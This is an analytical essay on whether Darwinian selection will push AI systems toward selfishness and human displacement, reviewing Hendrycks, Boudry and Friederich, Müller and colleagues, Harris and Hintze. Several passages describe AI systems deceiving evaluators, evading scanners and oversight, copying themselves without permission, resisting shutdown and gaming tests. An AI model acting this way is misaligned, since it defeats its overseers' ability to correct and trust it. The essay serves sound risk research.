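Modern evolutionary theory does not rank species on a ladder of progress. Natural selection makes a variant common if it leaves more copies than its rivals, whether or not it is cleverer or more complex. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, and lost it because they did better without one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also rejects the ladder. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he criticizes technologists who welcome machine successors, such as the AI researcher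 Jürgen Schmidhuber, for confusing evolution with progress. Sceptics who point out that evolution has no direction are right, but this refutes only the older argument, which relied on the ladder. Under the modern argument, machines may displace people even if the result is worse for everybody, including the machines.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks gives the most developed case for the displacement premise. In outline:

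1. Natural selection operates wherever variants differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between states will weaken deliberate control over which AI systems spread, so natural selection will do much of the choosing.
4. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits.
5. The mechanisms that make animals help each other will not make AI systems help people.
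6. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and if they are also more capable than people, humanity may lose control of its future.

The conditions in the first step are known as Lewontin's conditions, after the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. They are variation, heredity (which Hendrycks calls "retention") and differences in fitness, meaning how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

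AI systems vary. Developers build many of them, and armies, companies and private users adapt them to different purposes. Hendrycks and LeCun both doubt that one all-powerful machine will appear overnight. LeCun finds this reassuring, but Hendrycks thinks gradual progress by many developers supplies the variation that selection works on.

Heredity is easy to show as well, because anyone with the files can copy a model exactly. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its design, data and training environment from earlier ones. Hendrycks adds that traits can persist through imitation alone. In his example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. A recent simulation study, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, goes further and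 argues that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. The argument about AI hardly depends on this result, since software is so easy to copy.

Fitness differs whenever people adopt, copy or imitate some systems more than others, as they plainly do.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports the claim that Darwinian reasoning extends beyond biology with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes over time. In words, the change has two parts. One is selection, which depends on how strongly the trait goes together with leaving more copies. The other is transmission, which depends on how far the copies differ from their originals. In symbols:

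Δ*Z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)] / *W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait and *Z* is the population's average. An individual leaves *w* copies, and *W* is the average of *w*. The copies' average trait differs from their original's by *d*. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over the population.

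Suppose that half of all AI agents are cautious and half are reckless, in that they skip safety checks to finish sooner. Set *z* to 0 for the cautious agents and 1 for the reckless ones, so that *Z* is the reckless share. In each cycle a cautious agent leaves 1 copy and a reckless agent leaves 1.1, because customers like speed. The copies are exact, so *d* is zero. Then:

- *W* = (0.5 × 1.1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.05
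- Cov(*w*, *z*) = 0.55 − (1.05 × 0.5) = 0.025
- Δ*Z* = 0.025 / 1.05, or about 0.024

The ratio of reckless to cautious agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle, so the reckless share rises from 50% to 52.4% in the first. After 20 cycles the ratio is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, and the reckless share is about 87%. After 50 cycles it is more than 99%. If a cycle takes a week, the first 20 take less than five months. This is why Hendrycks emphasizes the number of generations. A small advantage that would take centuries to spread among humans could spread among programs before a regulator could complete a consultation.

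The transmission term can reverse this result. Suppose that in every cycle developers find 5% of the new reckless copies and retrain them to be cautious. For reckless agents *d* is −0.05, and the average of *w* × *d* is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.0275. This slightly outweighs the 0.025 from selection, so the reckless share begins to fall and eventually settles at 45%. If developers retrained more than one in eleven of the new reckless copies, the reckless variant would die out.

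The equation is bookkeeping, and it applies to dairy cows and paperback novels as much as to wild animals. It does not specify which traits leave more copies, or whether people or circumstances determine this. Showing that AI meets Lewontin's conditions therefore establishes much less than it may seem to. The argument depends mainly on the claims about competition and selfishness.

### Competition and selfish traits

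Hendrycks explains the role of competition with a story about companies that use AI agents. At first people check everything the agents do. After months without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and the companies give the agents vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule has every option that an agent with the stricter rule has, plus a few more, so on average it earns more and other companies copy it.

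Hendrycks points to the history of AI for evidence. Deep Blue followed rules that its programmers could read. The neural networks that replaced such programs were more versatile, but even their developers could not fully explain them. Developers adopted them anyway because they performed better. This shows that competition can lead people to give up a safety property they value. It is weaker evidence that competition makes AI systems selfish, since a system can be hard to understand without being hostile. The comparison between the two rules also leaves out the costs of breaking the law, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Where these are large enough, the stricter agent earns more. Hendrycks acknowledges that some economic incentives favor safety but thinks that the demand for performance outweighs them.

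Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense. A selfish system behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't plan this. The behavior persists because flukes that caused it left more offspring. Hendrycks suggests several traits that could spread among AI systems in the same way. One is appearing useful, which can win users as effectively as being useful. Another is being hard to switch off. If a company can remove one system in an afternoon but would have to halt its operations for a month to remove another, the second is more likely to be running in ten years.

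The definition is so broad that it weakens the conclusion. Hendrycks says that a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense, but so is a tractor that replaces farm workers. It is easy to believe that AI systems will be selfish in this broad sense, but that is not very alarming. His conclusion that they will have no motivation to cooperate with people also requires that harming or deceiving people spreads a system better than serving them does. This may well be true in some markets and false in others.

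The argument also conflates two contests. In one, AI systems compete with each other for users and computers, as the cautious and reckless agents do in the example above. In the other, they compete with people. Fitness in this second contest is closer to a share of the work and the decisions than to biological fitness, since people who lose their jobs to machines do not for that reason have fewer children. Hendrycks argues that machines will win this contest by a wide margin, partly because their hardware is perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. At that speed, a machine could do the equivalent of 11 days of thinking in one second. "Displacement" here means that people are no longer in control. Whether they would also die out is a separate question.

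### Why animal cooperation may not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of kindness. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Selection might therefore produce machines that are kind to people. In reply, Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms behind such behavior.

Reciprocity works when two individuals meet repeatedly and each can return the other's help, or when a reputation for helping attracts help. It might hold between people and machines of similar ability. Hendrycks argues that once machines are much more capable, people will have little to offer in return, much as ravens have little to offer us. This conclusion is probably premature because, as Blake Richards and colleagues argued, machines would still need people to supply power and chips. Butler rested his hopes on the same dependence,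 which would protect people only while it lasted. Companies are already working to automate factories and power grids.

Kin selection favors helping a relative when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the loss to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one-half, so kin selection favors a sacrifice if the brother or sister gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between a person and a program *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough for kin selection to favor one helping the other. Two copies of the same program, however, are like identical twins. If kin selection influences AI at all, it will tend to make AI systems favor each other.

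Group selection has a similar drawback. Cooperative groups can defeat uncooperative ones, but this encourages loyalty within the group and hostility toward outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help their own troop and attack their neighbors. A group of AI systems would include people only if people made it more effective.

The remaining consideration is morality, which includes Franzen's belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would value humanity. Hendrycks points out that this belief needs three assumptions: moral truths exist and can be discovered by reasoning, they are good for humans when machines apply them, and machines that know them will act on them. The second is less obvious than it sounds, because a machine convinced that it should maximize total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy for the pleasure they produce. All three assumptions could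 be true, but Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on them.

These replies are reasonably convincing about evolution without human intervention. They show that selection would not automatically make machines friendly, but not that it would make them dangerous. Hendrycks puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain selfish systems. He also accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process. His premise that machines would displace humans therefore depends on people failing to take these steps, and a sceptic can attack it by arguing that people will take them.

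### Danger below human level

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with machines that surpass people. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that evolution could make AI dangerous well before it reaches that point. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they expect such systems soon. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they call human-level intelligence "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" and suggest that the ability to keep evolving toward greater complexity may be a more critical milestone.

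Their main illustration is the rabies virus, which has no brain yet manipulates the mammals it infects. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the rest of the reasoning. AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert something that people need to survive. Attempts to control the copying will then select for variants that escape, unless the control is perfect.

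This selection can be strong. Suppose that one rogue program in 10,000 can evade a scanner, that its copies inherit the ability, and that each sweep of the scanner deletes 99% of the others. The survivors multiply again between sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of evaders to other rogue programs by 100, so evaders make up about 1% of the population after the first sweep, 50% after the second and 99% after the third. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. But if no program can evade the scanner at first, and none acquires the ability in time, repeated sweeps can remove them all, just as smallpox has been eliminated outside laboratories.

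The rabies example supports part of the conclusion by showing that evolution can produce something harmful and manipulative without intelligence. But rabies has never come close to displacing mammals, and it could not survive without them. The claim about resources has a similar gap, because every living thing that multiplies eventually runs into a shortage, a predator or a defense. To threaten humanity's existence, a replicator would have to keep growing after people noticed it and fought back. Intelligence would help a great deal with that, so a replicator well below human level could more plausibly cause serious damage than displace humans.

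How likely machines are to displace humans depends on who controls the machines' reproduction. Müller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and decide which systems to copy, as a farmer does with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a computer world from the early 1990s, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Without anyone designing them, parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own, followed by parasites of those parasites.

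Müller and colleagues do not think that breeding AI is safe. Farmers selected cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which a system would also use to deceive its breeders or escape. In their view, breeding AI therefore reduces the advantage that lets people control the breeding. AI also evolves faster than livestock, because it can inherit what earlier versions learned and designers, human or artificial, can improve it deliberately. Farmer and Belin had predicted this fast, Lamarckian evolution 35 years earlier.

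They recommend that people keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Regulators would then have to know when a system had become evolvable enough to need such control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that nobody has yet defined the distinction between breeders and ecosystems in a way that regulators could measure. Without such a measure, it is also hard to settle how close today's AI is to an ecosystem, a question that Boudry and the three researchers have since debated in the same journal.

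## The objection that AI is bred by people, not selected in the wild

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun gave a short answer to the idea that machines would compete with people for control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors. Intelligence helps an animal or a machine reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. It does not create a wish for power, they wrote, "any more than horns do". In outline:

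1. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection built those instincts into their nervous systems.
2. Intelligence does not produce such instincts by itself.
3. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
4. So AI systems will lack these instincts unless people put them in.

They support the second step with the example of elephants. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in close cooperative groups with no clear order of dominance, while the males fight over mates. This is decent evidence that intelligence can exist without dominance. But a female elephant still wants to stay alive, and that wish alone would be enough for a machine to resist being switched off.

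The last step assumes that a drive for survival comes either from evolution or from a programmer. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt this. Hendrycks disputes the third step, arguing that selection acts on AI too. Even if every step holds, the conclusion concerns only a machine takeover. Zador and LeCun accept that, at worst, humans might command armies of superintelligent robots in a third world war. That could be an existential catastrophe even if no machine wanted power.

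### More and less Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich defend a view close to Zador and LeCun's that does not depend on the third step. They accept that AI development may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that these conditions are minimal and so cover processes with very different results.

To tell such processes apart, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. It works like a graph with one axis for each way in which evolving populations can differ, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Each population is a point on the graph. Textbook cases of natural selection cluster in one region. Further out are marginal cases, such as a growing empire, which may beat its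 rivals without having offspring, and most computer viruses, which multiply without varying.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the textbook cases:

| Dimension | Evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
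| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | No one chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The first three differences weaken natural selection without stopping it. Cells misread about one letter of DNA in 100,000 as they copy it, and their repair machinery corrects most of these errors, but enough survive to supply evolution with new variants. Hendrycks does not specify what would supply new variants of AI. Borrowing matters because selection builds up complex traits within a line of descent. If every company adopts a good idea within months, the lines mix and none keeps its advantage for long.

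Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row. Even if variation were random, an intelligent selector could decide what survives, and that changes which traits to expect.

### What domestication means

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers, and used their results to make natural selection believable. He also distinguished natural selection from breeding, writing that "Man selects only for his own good". The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's terms, finds this criterion in use by the second half of the nineteenth century and still present in many modern definitions. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

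AI is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if they don't. Boudry and Friederich argue that all AI so far has been domesticated. People decided which models to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild.

Critics point out that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He includes breeding when he shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but relies on what *blind* selection does to wild animals when he infers that AI will become selfish. The inference fails if selection includes breeding. For example, many dog breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating. This process met Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differing fitness, yet it made many breeds meek.

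The criticism is sound, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think that people will select for selfish traits or fail to select against them. The technical sense of "selfish" does not provide one because, as Boudry and Friederich remark, it also applies to the genes that make a cocker spaniel cute.

They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI for how well it kills. The reassurance therefore depends on what the breeders want and whether their selection produces it.

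Deception might prevent people from getting the traits they select for, since a system that understood how it was being selected could hide the traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from the designers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They note that if deceptive AI caused a catastrophe by some other route, it would be small comfort that natural selection was not to blame.

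### Why a market is not the wild

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to take control over selection away from the people who breed AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that markets can produce results nobody intended, and that products vary, inherit features from earlier products, and succeed or fail. But what a market rewards depends on customers, regulators and courts.

Air travel became far safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about safety and accidents are expensive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, settlements over Pan Am's security failures helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy with accidents included, although critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would neglect safety.

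These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are less useful for forecasting AI, because airline passengers choose the airline and also bear the risk of a crash. Competition rewards safety much less when the harm falls on strangers, as with air pollution. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell on Hugging Face rather than on OpenAI's customers. Airlines also learned from a long series of accidents, each of which the rest of the industry survived.

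Boudry and Friederich name two other differences. The first is that a reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, which engineers can list and guard against, whereas a general AI system could do harm in countless ways. They answer that a system with many uses will face many tests, none of which rewards selfishness. The second is that engineers understand a jet engine much better than they understand a neural network. Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing what a gene was, though they admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Farming succeeded despite such rare failures, but the example is less comforting where one failure could be enormous.

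Boudry and Friederich's conclusion is conditional. If AI systems competed for survival over many generations, they would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots, behind a giant wall, fight for control of the factory that makes them, and the winners reproduce. They cannot rule out that somebody will build such a thing, or that AI will go feral by accident. They write that the paper "should not be taken as encouragement to let our guard down" or to assume that the risks are negligible.

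Boudry and Friederich close by suggesting that natural selection is losing its influence on Earth. People and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals, and people largely control how the livestock breed. A superintelligent machine would presumably also design its successors rather than leave them to blind trial and error. Boudry and Friederich accept that one could loosely describe this as AI "outcompeting" humans, and that such scenarios deserve to be taken seriously. This is a large concession, because the displacement premise requires that machines replace people, whether blind selection or the machines' own foresight gives them the advantage. The paper considerably weakens Hendrycks's case for the premise but does not refute the premise itself.

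### The exchange of 2026

In their April 2026 warning about evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticized Boudry and Friederich for assuming that someone controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public. Even if a company selects for docility, the platforms, hobbyists and criminals who later adapt its model may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters.

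Boudry replied that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people with different tastes and no central plan, and he argued that such variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn into one selfish type. Someone who adapts a model for crime is still a breeder, and the harm comes from that person's intentions, much as the addictiveness of cigarettes comes from tobacco companies. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the version of his essay published in Quillette, he wrote, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

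He is right about who would be to blame, but the risk is just as large whether a dangerous system comes from blind evolution or from a malicious breeder. Breeders' varied tastes make it unlikely that most AI will become dangerous, but they also make it more likely that some breeder will want something terrible.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful ones get descendants. Müller and colleagues thought it was moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry points out that standard coding tests, chosen by people, largely decide which agents succeed. He also disputes the worry that breeding AI for intelligence reduces human control over it, arguing that chess programs have long been far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves,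 while the worry is about systems that are good at planning, persuasion and hacking.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a condensed version of Boudry's case, together with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI grows more complex, its breeders will be able to judge only its phenotype, or outward behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that nearly all domestication relied on judging the phenotype, and that dog breeders got the dogs they wanted without knowing what was going on inside them.

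Dog breeders select for observed behavior, which works well for making typical behavior docile. That is enough for dogs, because a rare failure is a bite, but the method is poor at ruling out a failure that must never happen even once. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be nearly 3 in 10,000, so a system that handles a million tasks a day could fail almost 300 times a day. A sufficiently capable AI system might also work out that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, which a dog cannot do.

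Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that because some experts fear the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that a special rule for irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable. None of this is evidence about how likely feral AI is.

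### What selection in machine learning acts on

Boudry quotes a more fundamental objection from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. A gazelle that escapes a lion can pass on its genes, but a running copy of a model gains no descendants by staying switched on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve its score, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that work best.

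Drexler also notes that developers increasingly build AI from many specialized models, which they start for one short task and then stop. Such a system contains no lasting individual that could have an interest in its own survival.

Boudry concludes that language models do not really deceive. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the mimicry helps its genes spread. He says a deployed language model gets no similar benefit from its lies, so they only look like deception, which the model learned to imitate from human writing. He grants that even the appearance can be worrying.

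Drexler's description fits the way companies now train models, and it is a good reason not to expect models to have an animal's instinct for survival. It is weaker evidence that models won't mislead people. If human raters reward answers that sound right, training strengthens whatever makes an answer sound right, including stating falsehoods confidently, even if the model gains nothing from it.

A model's effect on people can also influence whether it survives. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm, then brought it back for paying customers within days because users protested. People made every decision, so GPT-4o remained domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. But users' attachment to the model helped keep it running even though the company had planned to retire it.

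### When AI designs its own successors

Boudry and Friederich discuss AI that directs its own evolution only briefly. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has worked out a mathematical model of a halfway stage in which AI systems design their successors while people still decide which systems get computers to run on. In Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the amount of each program changes from one generation to the next as follows:

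*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = the sum of *Q*ₘₙ × *f*ₙ × *y*ₙ(*t*) over all programs *n*

Here *y*ₙ(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, and *Q*ₘₙ is the probability that program *n* designs program *m* as its successor. The fitness *f*ₙ is the amount of computing people give to the descendants of *n*. People control *f* but not *Q*, because each program determines what it designs.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because each program might design a successor slightly worse than itself. A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation, so even a very fit program dies out if it designs poor successors. The average is geometric, so a line whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2 (the square root of 1 × 4) and eventually overtakes a line that stays at 1.9.

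Harris then adds a condition he calls locking, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself that makes identical copies forever. Progress can then no longer disappear. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness climbs toward the highest value any reachable program could have.

Suppose now that people judge the programs partly by impression, so that a program gains resources both by being useful and by fooling its evaluators. Harris writes fitness as a sum:

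*f* = *f*(capability) + *f*(deception)

In the model, fitness is the sum of capability and deceptiveness, which evolve independently. The highest possible fitness is therefore the maximum of one plus the maximum of the other. Since average fitness approaches that total, both must approach their maximum, so selection favors the systems that are most capable and most deceptive.

In an invented example, an honest system of the highest ability has a fitness of 10, and deception adds 2. Deceivers that start at 1% of the population make up about half of it after 25 generations.

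Harris's model bears on Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception, which was that a deceiver must already be selfish and that nobody had explained how the trait would build up over generations. In the model, programs need no motive to deceive. Some designs happen to mislead evaluators, so they receive more computing power and leave more successors. People control the resources throughout, so the AI is still domesticated by the usual test, yet it becomes deceptive.

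The result assumes that deception increases fitness, which Boudry would dispute. He argues that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces fitness. That is true of the deception they catch. In the example above, suppose that people catch a deceiver with probability *q* and then give it no resources. Its expected fitness is 12 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds the honest system's 10 whenever *q* is below one-sixth. Catching deceivers more often than that makes honesty the better strategy on average, but it still favors the deceivers that are hardest to catch.

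Harris suggests that people could reduce the danger by allocating resources according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Selection would then no longer favor fooling people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the test. A harder problem is that nobody has an automatic test for some of the qualities people most need to check, such as honesty and good judgment. High average performance is not enough either, because a single badly designed program could cause a disaster that outweighs everything the others achieve.

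Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal. Its programs do not communicate, merge their code or adapt to what people do. It also omits that a more capable system is probably a better deceiver, and that people can use AI to check other AI. These omissions make the model useless for predicting dates or probabilities, but it does show that people can control reproduction without controlling the result.

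A breeder can also choose the wrong goal by accident. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an experiment with very small models that copied themselves with occasional errors. When the experiment favored models that copied themselves quickly, one mutant was fast because it barely trained its offspring. In one generation it took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

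### Whether language models can copy themselves and vary

Feral evolution requires systems that can copy themselves without human help and whose copies differ in ways they pass on. Experimental results so far differ greatly between these two requirements.

Copying is the easier condition for AI to meet. Hintze cites a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues as showing that AI agents could copy the files that contain their own model. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which models made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues agree that such copying is not yet evolution, but argue that it could lead to it.

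Exact copies do not vary, so a model that spreads by copying its files does not evolve. If several different models spread this way, selection could still act, but it could only favor variants that already existed. Hintze, who studies artificial life, therefore tried other kinds of reproduction, and very small models did evolve. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parents rose from 5.5% to 92%, and another line of models learned to perform a simple task perfectly.

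Selection can also bring evolution in software to a halt. Most random changes are harmful, so selection favors accurate copying, and software, unlike living things, can reduce its error rate to zero. In a version of the experiment where the models passed on their internal numbers directly, many populations degenerated until they died out, and others improved slightly and then stalled. Twelve populations independently lost the ability to mutate, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

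Reproduction with variation was much harder for a real language model, even one of the smallest available. Its offspring learned to reproduce almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that an offspring with about two-thirds of the parent's knowledge would take 10 to 16 days to produce, and that producing 100 of them on one high-end consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years. He concludes that evolving a population of good copies is infeasible for now, and that a current large model would be too big to spread in secret.

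These findings support Boudry's view that blind evolution of capable AI is not close, though it is less clear how long they will do so. The four and a half years assume a single card. A hundred cards would finish in about two weeks, but a leading model would need vastly more because it is so much larger than Hintze's. Hintze also did not test a route in which a model copies itself exactly and then trains the copy further on material that the model passes on and varies. The copy would keep its parent's abilities and add new ones, much as in the Lamarckian evolution that Farmer and Belin expected. Whether this can happen depends on the tools and data available to a model as well as on the model itself, which is why Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system.

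AI could also reproduce outside human control without evolving, if a capable model made exact copies of itself without permission. The copies would have the same abilities and behave as well or as badly as the original, so the danger would depend on what its developers had made.

### Computer worms as a precedent

Boudry calls computer viruses and worms, which copy themselves without permission, a "decades-long natural experiment". They have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and have not come close to bringing down civilization. A new virus has an advantage until defenders learn to recognize it and repair the weakness it uses.

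This is good evidence against Bill Joy's suggestion that anything that can copy itself will quickly get out of control. It is weaker evidence about evolving AI, because most viruses do not vary, and those that rewrite their own code to avoid detection do so only because a programmer gave them that ability. The history of worms is therefore mainly a contest between human attackers and human defenders. An ordinary worm cannot spread further once people have fixed the weaknesses its author knew about, whereas an AI agent can look for new ones.

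The record also includes some luck. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the machines it could infect in about ten minutes, too fast for anyone to respond. It did limited damage largely because its author had written it only to spread. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, built to destroy data, caused losses usually estimated at around $10 billion.

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that they would be very hard to eradicate because every attempt would favor the systems that evaded it. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. But he denies that feral AI would end the world. He expects a long arms race in which neither side wins for good, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

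The one exception Boudry mentions is that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. Of his examples, this is the closest to the case people fear, because a very intelligent species was competing with much less intelligent ones. Boudry answers that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. His optimism about feral AI therefore depends on domesticated systems being roughly as capable as the feral ones and reliably staying on the human side.

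## Whether competition with machines would end in human extinction

Boudry thinks that feral AI would not end the world. The question of extinction arises for any machines that outcompete people, however they came to do so. People could lose influence or numbers without dying out, and they could lose one without the other. Cattle have no say in their future, yet there are more than a billion of them because people want them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, but the survivors still ran Europe and its population recovered.

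The displacement premise implies an existential catastrophe only if the competition ends in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A decline in population would not be enough, because a smaller humanity that governed itself could recover.

### A model of two competitors

Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, to work out when one competitor eliminates another. Each population grows until it fills the room its environment has for it, and its rival takes up some of that room. For humans (*H*) and machines (*M*):

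d*H*/d*t* = *r* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *aM*)/*K*)

d*M*/d*t* = *u* × *M* × (1 − (*M* + *bH*)/*L*)

*K* is the number of humans there could be without machines, and *L* is the number of machines there could be without humans. The human population grows at rate *r* and the machine population at rate *u*. Each machine takes up the room of *a* humans, and each human takes up the room of *b* machines.

The weaker competitor survives if it can recover when it is rare. Suppose that machines have filled their environment and only a few humans remain. Then *M* is about *L* and *H* is close to zero, so the human population grows if *aL* is less than *K*.

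Suppose that humans alone could number 10 units and machines 1,000. The critical value of *a* is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

- If each machine unit costs humans 0.005 of a unit, the machines take up 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 units of human room. Humans persist at about 5 units, half of what they could have been.
- If each machine unit costs humans 0.02 of a unit, the machines take up 20 units, which is more than all the room humans have. The human population shrinks to nothing.

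In the model, the second outcome is a gradual decline through competition rather than war, and it could take a very long time. If 10 units are eight billion people and *r* is 1% a year, humanity would take about 1,500 years to fall to a thousand people in a world already full of machines.

Humans also have the advantage of being here first. *Phase Plane Analysis on Time Scales for a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (2026) restates the condition for a balance with both populations present, which is that either each competitor can exclude the other or neither can. When each can, the balance is unstable and the outcome depends on the starting numbers. In the example, humans could keep a small machine population from growing if each human unit took up more than 100 units of the machines' room. A strict policy of switching off unwanted machines might have that effect, but it could fail if people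 adopted it after the machines had become numerous.

Whether humans survive depends on the product *aL*, so even a tiny overlap in needs (*a*) could drive them extinct if the machine population (*L*) can grow large enough. If machines could number a million units, humans would die out at any *a* above 0.00001.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. The equations also describe creatures that breed whenever they have room, whereas human birth rates have fallen furthest in rich countries. Competition may also be the wrong description, because if machines make food and medicine cheaper, *a* is negative and there is room for more people. The model therefore cannot predict extinction, but it does show that machines that outnumber or outperform people would not cause it unless they also took most of what people need.

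### Separate niches and mergers

Species with different needs can often coexist. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* gives the example of bacteria, which persisted after animals and plants evolved. Some still live much as they did before, and others now live in the guts of animals. People need oxygen and organic food but machines don't, so perhaps machines could mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

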